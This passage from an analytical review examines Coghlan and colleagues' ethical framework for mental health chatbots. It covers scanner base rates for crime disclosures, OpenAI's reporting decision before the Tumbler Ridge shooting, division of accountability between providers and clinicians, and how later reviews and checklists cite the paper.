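How well this works depends heavily on how rare genuine disclosures are. Imagine 100,000 conversations, of which 20 contain one. The scanner catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

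- True alerts: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- False alerts: 0.01 × 99,980 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are genuine: 19 ÷ 1,019 ≈ 1.9%

For every genuine alert, the scanner raises about 53 false ones, even though it seems accurate. Some of the false alerts might come from people writing fiction or describing a film. Others might come from people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who can have unwanted thoughts of harming a child as a symptom of the illness, without planning to act on them.

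If each alert took ten minutes to check, moderators would need about 170 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work for one person. Someone who has dismissed 50 alerts in a row may also be too quick to dismiss the next. Strangers would have read the private conversations of about 1,000 users who had disclosed no crime, which is a loss of privacy even if no report follows.

Automatic reporting, which Coghlan and colleagues mention as a theoretical option, would be far worse, since it would send police about 1,000 mistaken reports along with the 19 correct ones. But even if moderators reported 90% of the genuine cases they saw and only 2% of the false alerts, they would make 17 correct reports and 20 mistaken ones, so most of the people they reported would have disclosed no crime.

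The table shows how the result changes with a stricter scanner and with a service whose users disclose crimes more often. All the figures are invented.

| Scenario, per 100,000 conversations | True alerts | Missed disclosures | False alerts | Share of alerts genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scanner, 20 disclosures | 19 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Stricter scanner (catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1%), 20 disclosures | 14 | 6 | 100 | 12% |
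| Original scanner, 2,000 disclosures | 1,900 | 100 | 980 | 66% |

The stricter scanner flags 900 fewer people for needless review but misses five more disclosures. The last row might describe a service for survivors of abuse, where the same software is quite useful even though it performs poorly in a general app. A provider therefore needs to estimate how often its own users disclose crimes before relying on a vendor's accuracy figures.

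### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI was using a similar two-stage system in 2025, and one of its decisions was publicly disputed by early 2026. DW reported that on 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and then five children and a teacher at a local school before dying by suicide.

OpenAI had known about the shooter's ChatGPT account for eight months. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then considered referring it to police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer it because it did not identify "credible and imminent planning". Canadian police confirmed that the company contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*,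 2026).

The case tests the design that Coghlan and colleagues proposed, although ChatGPT is not a mental health chatbot and the reviewers were judging possible future violence, whereas the paper's examples are child abuse and domestic violence. The software flagged the account and people reviewed it, so the dispute is about the threshold for reporting. Coghlan and colleagues say of this threshold only that it can be hard to determine how certain one must be.

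OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referrals. O'Leary wrote that the company now recognises that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without ever discussing a target, means or time, and that it would refer the same account today. Mental health and behavioural experts help it assess difficult cases. The ban was a poor substitute for a referral because the shooter had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

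OpenAI explained its earlier restraint to the Globe and Mail by saying that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company. Coghlan and colleagues raise much the same worry about harm to users. The decision is also easy to judge too harshly in hindsight. O'Leary does not say how many similar accounts the reviewers declined to refer, and many of those accounts' owners may never have hurt anyone. Nobody knows whether a police visit in June would have prevented the attack the following February.

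Accounts differ on who made the decision. Fortune (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended contacting police, according to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Coghlan and colleagues give such decisions to an experienced moderator but don't consider whether executives may reverse them. A provider should settle that in advance and record who decided and why.

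The province filed its suit in California in September 2026, and no court has yet ruled on its claims. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has ever applied the duty to warn, which is central to the case, to an AI company. The legal uncertainty that Coghlan and colleagues described in 2023 therefore remained three years later. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for a national reporting threshold for AI companies, which would at least stop each company from choosing its own.

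Outsiders can't yet tell whether OpenAI's new threshold is good. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside the number of accounts reviewed and the share of referrals that police found justified. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

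The company has been less forthcoming about the shooting itself. The attorney general said it refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It has also gone to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Privacy may be a good reason to withhold a user's conversations from the public, but it is a weaker reason to withhold documents from a privacy regulator.

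### Who is accountable

Coghlan and colleagues take accountability to mean that the responsible parties, such as mental health practitioners and providers, follow the other principles and set up procedures for upholding them.

Coghlan and colleagues also want users to help shape both the chatbots and the rules that govern them. They quote Duggal and colleagues, who argue that a credible regulatory framework will emerge only if service users, patients, practitioners and providers design it together. One reason to involve users is that technology tends to come from concentrations of power, such as government agencies, large technology companies and their investors. Another is that developers who consult users poorly are more likely to waste money. Coghlan and colleagues would like participants to differ in age, race, gender and income, because these affect how people experience technology.

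Coghlan and colleagues admit that genuine participation isn't straightforward, but they don't say how much power participants should have. A company could hold two focus groups, change nothing and claim to have consulted. The threshold for reporting crimes would be a good place to give users a real say, because survivors of abuse and people visited by police after a mistaken report know better than a company's lawyers how much harm each kind of error does.

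The paper is vaguer about how the responsible parties should divide the work. The party it names changes from one duty to the next, and it names no one for data security.

| Duty | Party named by Coghlan and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Weigh risks and benefits | "Relevant parties" |
| Use representative training data | Developers and owners |
| Keep data secure | None |
| Store or destroy data after retirement | Owners |
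| Decide whether to report a crime | An experienced moderator, employer not specified |
| Know the legal risks of reporting or not reporting | "Those utilising chatbots" |

This matters a great deal when a clinic recommends another company's product, though it might not when one company builds a chatbot and runs it alone. HLTH reported that from 2023, clinicians at Akron Children's, a healthcare system in Ohio, recommended Woebot to some patients aged 13 to 17 who showed signs of depression or anxiety. Under Woebot Health's 2022 policy, partners did not receive users' conversations without consent, though clinical partners could receive survey answers and alerts about concerning language if the user had agreed.

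If a 15-year-old in such a programme wrote about abuse at home, the company would have the message but perhaps no legal duty to report it, and the clinician, who might have that duty, might never see it. The two organisations may have dealt with this in their contract, but the paper's recommendations would not have required them to.

A partner may also have to answer for the developer's decisions. When Woebot Health left the UK, Racing Welfare had to tell users, acknowledge that the news might distress them and direct them to its own counsellors. It could do this because it already ran a 24-hour telephone line, which a smaller charity might not have. Before launch, the developer, provider and clinician should therefore agree in writing who reads alerts at night, who contacts the authorities, and who deletes the data and supports users if the chatbot closes.

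## How later authors have cited the paper

At least three later publications cite Coghlan and colleagues. A scoping review from Amsterdam takes more than a dozen points from the paper, a checklist for designers groups it with frameworks that are hard to apply, and a German article on online counselling cites it twice in passing. None of the three argues against it at length.

### The Amsterdam review

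Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, reviewed the ethical concerns raised about AI chatbots acting as therapists. They searched seven databases in September 2024 and included 101 articles, 66 of which came from exploratory and citation searches. They sorted the concerns into ten themes, of which privacy came up most often (62 articles), followed by safety and harm (52) and justice (41). Only about a tenth of the articles used empirical methods such as surveys, so the counts measure how often academics raise a concern, which may differ from how much it troubles patients.

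The paper by Coghlan and colleagues is reference 31 in the review. The table lists eight of the points for which the review cites it, alone or with other works.

| Point | Where it appears in the review |
|---|---|
| Chatbots stop working in a power cut | Safety and harm |
| Providers should consider the disclosure of crimes | Safety and harm |
| Companies may have a duty to report what users tell an unsupervised chatbot | Responsibility and accountability |
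| Loss of privacy can cause mental harm and reduce control over personal information | Privacy and confidentiality |
| Benefit is uncertain, and chatbots may make matters worse if they replace human care | Effectiveness |
| The absence of professionals can undermine their role as experts | Concerns for health care workers' jobs |
| Providers should weigh risk and benefit for each purpose, and may find no justification | Further recommendations |
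| Patients should take part in development and research | Further recommendations |

The review by Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues cites only Coghlan and colleagues for the first three points, although it cites other authors on related questions, such as a duty to warn people whom a user threatens. It covers the paper's most distinctive topic in just a sentence or two, and doesn't discuss the proposed scanning system or the conflict between principles that makes reporting so difficult.

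The point about experts also takes on a different meaning in the review. Coghlan and colleagues worried that patients would miss out on a therapist's skills if no professional took part. The review puts the point under a heading about jobs, where it reads more like a worry about the professionals themselves.

Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues organise their discussion by the four medical principles rather than the five-principle framework, and they take their definition of explicability from Nunes Vilaza and McCashin. They discuss responsibility and accountability largely outside the four principles, although 31 of the articles they reviewed raise this theme. That is a fairly good argument for a fifth principle, even if they don't make it. But adding a heading for accountability wouldn't settle who is accountable, on which they found no consensus and Coghlan and colleagues are also vague.

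Deveci and Ekmekci (2026) examined Wysa, Youper, Amaha and Yuna in *Ethical evaluation of AI-supported mental health applications*. They found that the apps' terms of service generally placed substantial responsibility on users and limited the provider's liability.

The review comes closest to challenging the paper when it compares chatbots with people. Coghlan and colleagues mostly measure a chatbot against a skilled, attentive therapist. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues point out that practitioners can also cause harm, for instance when short of time, and ask whether harm from a chatbot is any worse. They also ask whether care below the usual standard is acceptable when the alternative is no care. One article in their review notes that a distracted or burnt-out therapist may also perform empathy without feeling it.

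Parks, Travers and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?*, pursue that last question further. They quote a patient who says they would "receive nothing" without a chatbot, and argue that withholding digital products may carry more risk than offering them. All six authors worked for Unmind, which sells a chatbot, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But the patient makes a good point, which Coghlan and colleagues consider only briefly, in their example of a waiting list.

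The review also includes a possible way to keep a lightly tested chatbot away from people too ill to use it safely, a problem the paper leaves open. Knox and colleagues suggested in 2023 that people should consult a human therapist, for instance by video, and give informed consent before they get access. This would take up some of therapists' already scarce time, though far less than a course of treatment.

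### Suicide, dependence and deception

The review's most common safety concern, raised in twenty articles, is how a chatbot responds to suicidal users and other crises. These include an article that D'Alfonso, one of the six authors of the paper by Coghlan and colleagues, published alone in 2020, but not the joint paper itself. The joint paper has no section on suicide and mentions people at risk of harming themselves only in passing, as a case in which a government might be authorised to use chatbot data.

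The scanning system that Coghlan and colleagues propose could pick up suicidal messages, but they designed it to help decide whether to report someone. A suicidal user needs a good reply at once, and a moderator who reads the alert the next morning may be too late. Authors in the review suggest more suitable measures, such as giving local helpline numbers and offering to store a trusted relative's contact details.

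Giving users a helpline number may not be enough either. In *Balancing risks and benefits*, Hipgrave, Goldie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 mental health clinicians, most of them Australian, and showed them a recorded demonstration of a chatbot built on ChatGPT. When the fictional client disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot suggested calling Lifeline, a crisis service. Some clinicians were concerned that it neither offered more support nor contacted a service itself. Several asked for such chatbots to be linked to services that can respond, though the sample was small and many participants knew the interviewers.

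The omission looks more serious now than it did in 2023. Deveci and Ekmekci begin with reports of adolescents who talked to chatbots before taking their own lives. They tested apps with one standard scenario, and the replies varied, particularly in how they handled a crisis. They also found little independent evidence that the apps' crisis detection works.

The paper is also weak on dependence. Coghlan and colleagues count round-the-clock availability among the attractions of chatbots, while nine articles in the review treat it as a risk. A user may come to prefer a companion that is always available and positive, and then see less of other people or avoid professional help. Suggested remedies include daily time limits and prompts to do something offline.

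Potential users share the concern. In *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 32 people aged 18 to 30. The participants' fears included unhealthy dependence and inappropriate attachment, but they also wanted a chatbot to be warm and personable. This is hard to reconcile with their fears, because warmth that helps someone open up can also make it harder to stop using the chatbot. The five principles could help a designer think through this conflict, but Coghlan and colleagues don't apply them to it.

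Coghlan and colleagues do a little better on deception, which the review discusses together with the tendency to credit chatbots with human qualities. In their history of chatbots, they warn that users may think they are talking to a person, and that some products don't make it clear that they are chatbots. They also define explicability as requiring transparency about the nature of the technology. Yet their four recommendations don't include having providers disclose that the chatbot is not human.

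Disclosure would not remove the ELIZA effect, and according to the review, some patients may still believe that a person or a malevolent force is behind the chatbot. Gray, one author in the review, proposes letting users choose a "deception mode" with more human features. That respects the choice of a well-informed adult, but it would be a poor option for a child or someone with delusions.

### A checklist for designers

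Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues (2026) cite the paper twice, as reference 16, in *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots*. They first group it with other ethical frameworks and design principles, which they say are often difficult to apply directly in practice, but they don't say which of its recommendations a designer would struggle with. Their criticism is partly fair, because a programmer can't work out what to build from an instruction to weigh risk and benefit, but the paper's scanning proposal is quite concrete. They later cite the paper, with two other works, on the use of principles such as beneficence and justice.

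Haran and colleagues made their checklist by searching Google Scholar for studies published between 1989 and 2023, selecting 43 and looking for recurring themes. They tried a first version on Woebot and then refined it. The final checklist has 38 yes-or-no items under nine headings. They acknowledge that they did not review the literature rigorously, and they leave it to future researchers to ask clinicians and users whether the checklist is useful.

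The Woebot test relied on what the company had made public. The company explained Woebot's therapeutic methods and admitted that the chatbot was unsuitable for crises. But it gave no figures for the accuracy of Woebot's responses and didn't make clear who carried out its annual privacy assessments. Important information was often deep in its web pages, where few users would find it. Haran and colleagues concluded that Woebot met several of their principles. They suggest rating transparency and empathy on a scale from 1 to 5 instead of with a simple yes or no. They published no item-by-item results, so another auditor can't check their judgements.

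| Topic | Coghlan and colleagues | Haran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build the chatbot | First step of the assessment | No item, and no stance on whether such chatbots should exist |
| Suicide and self-harm | No specific guidance | Detect, respond and direct users to emergency services |
| Disclosed crimes | Scanning, then a human moderator | No item |
| Dependence | No recommendation | Explain the chatbot's limits to avoid over-reliance |
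| Closing the chatbot | Notify users, and store or destroy data safely | No item |

The checklist therefore supplies the most important thing the paper lacks, but it can't replace the paper, because a provider could tick every box for a chatbot it should never have built. The checklist also has no item on closing down a chatbot, even though Woebot's app had shut about six months before the checklist appeared.

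Some checklist items conflict. A designer should avoid over-reliance but also build rapport over time, use a human-like tone where appropriate and add delays that mimic natural conversation. An artificial delay does little but make a program seem more human. Nine items concern the style and quality of conversation, while only one requires the provider to keep data confidential and not exploit it. Haran and colleagues call the items minimal requirements, yet few people would reject a safe, effective chatbot for not using their name. A designer who can't satisfy every item must decide which matter most, and the checklist is no more help with that than the five principles.

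It also doesn't specify how well a chatbot must detect emergencies to get a tick. Parks and colleagues, who do not cite the paper, describe a way to measure this for chatbots built on large language models. A second AI system simulates the user and holds many conversations with the chatbot, because the chatbot's replies vary from one run to the next. Another AI system scores the replies against written criteria, after experts have compared its scores with their own. Parks and colleagues also want patients to help set the criteria and rate conversations. The method could show, for example, that a chatbot missed 3 of 200 simulated suicidal users, which is more informative than a tick. That figure would be misleading if real users expressed themselves less clearly than simulated ones.

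### Other sets of principles

Steigerwald, Burghardt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling*, cite the paper (reference 8) first on how algorithms blur the boundaries of counselling, and then among works that mention further ethical considerations. Their own four principles are privacy, fairness, autonomy and accountability, which they say recur across professional codes, regulation and the academic literature. They think beneficence, non-maleficence and explicability typically elaborate these four or vary with the context.

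This clearly departs from the five-principle framework, though they don't argue against it. The departure seems a mistake, because beneficence is the principle that would lead a provider to notice if a chatbot helped nobody. A chatbot could fail in this way even if it protected data, treated all users alike, disclosed that it was a machine and had a clearly accountable owner.

Steigerwald and colleagues are more useful on tools that clients never see. Coghlan and colleagues assume in most of their advice that the user talks to the chatbot, but other systems suggest wording to a human helper. One such system, HAILEY, increased the empathy of replies by 19.6% in a randomised trial with 300 peer supporters. The person receiving such a reply may benefit from it without knowing that AI shaped it. Steigerwald and colleagues think clients deserve an informed choice about this, but worry that too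 much disclosure could disrupt the relationship.

Later work can state similar principles without having been influenced by the paper. Parks and colleagues ask that a chatbot's responses benefit users, avoid harm, be fair, promote autonomy and be transparent. These criteria are very close to the paper's five principles, but Parks and colleagues based them on guidance from the World Health Organization and on their own experience.

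Authors also disagree about which ethical principle transparency falls under. Coghlan and colleagues place it under explicability, and Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues under autonomy. Alotaibi and Sas (2026) place it under beneficence in *There is a Place for it*, an interview study of 18 British practitioners that does not cite Coghlan and colleagues. The choice can affect what a provider discloses. If transparency matters only because it benefits users, a provider may feel entitled to withhold upsetting information for the users' own good. If it is a matter of autonomy, or a principle in its own right, the provider needs a stronger reason to withhold it.

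In workshops run by Poulsen and colleagues, some young people feared that a chatbot's prediction of worsening mental health could distress users and put them off seeking care. The prevailing view, however, was that withholding information by design is disempowering and unethical. Coghlan and colleagues don't consider that transparency may cause harm. A provider could ask users at the start whether they want to see such predictions, and let them change their minds later.
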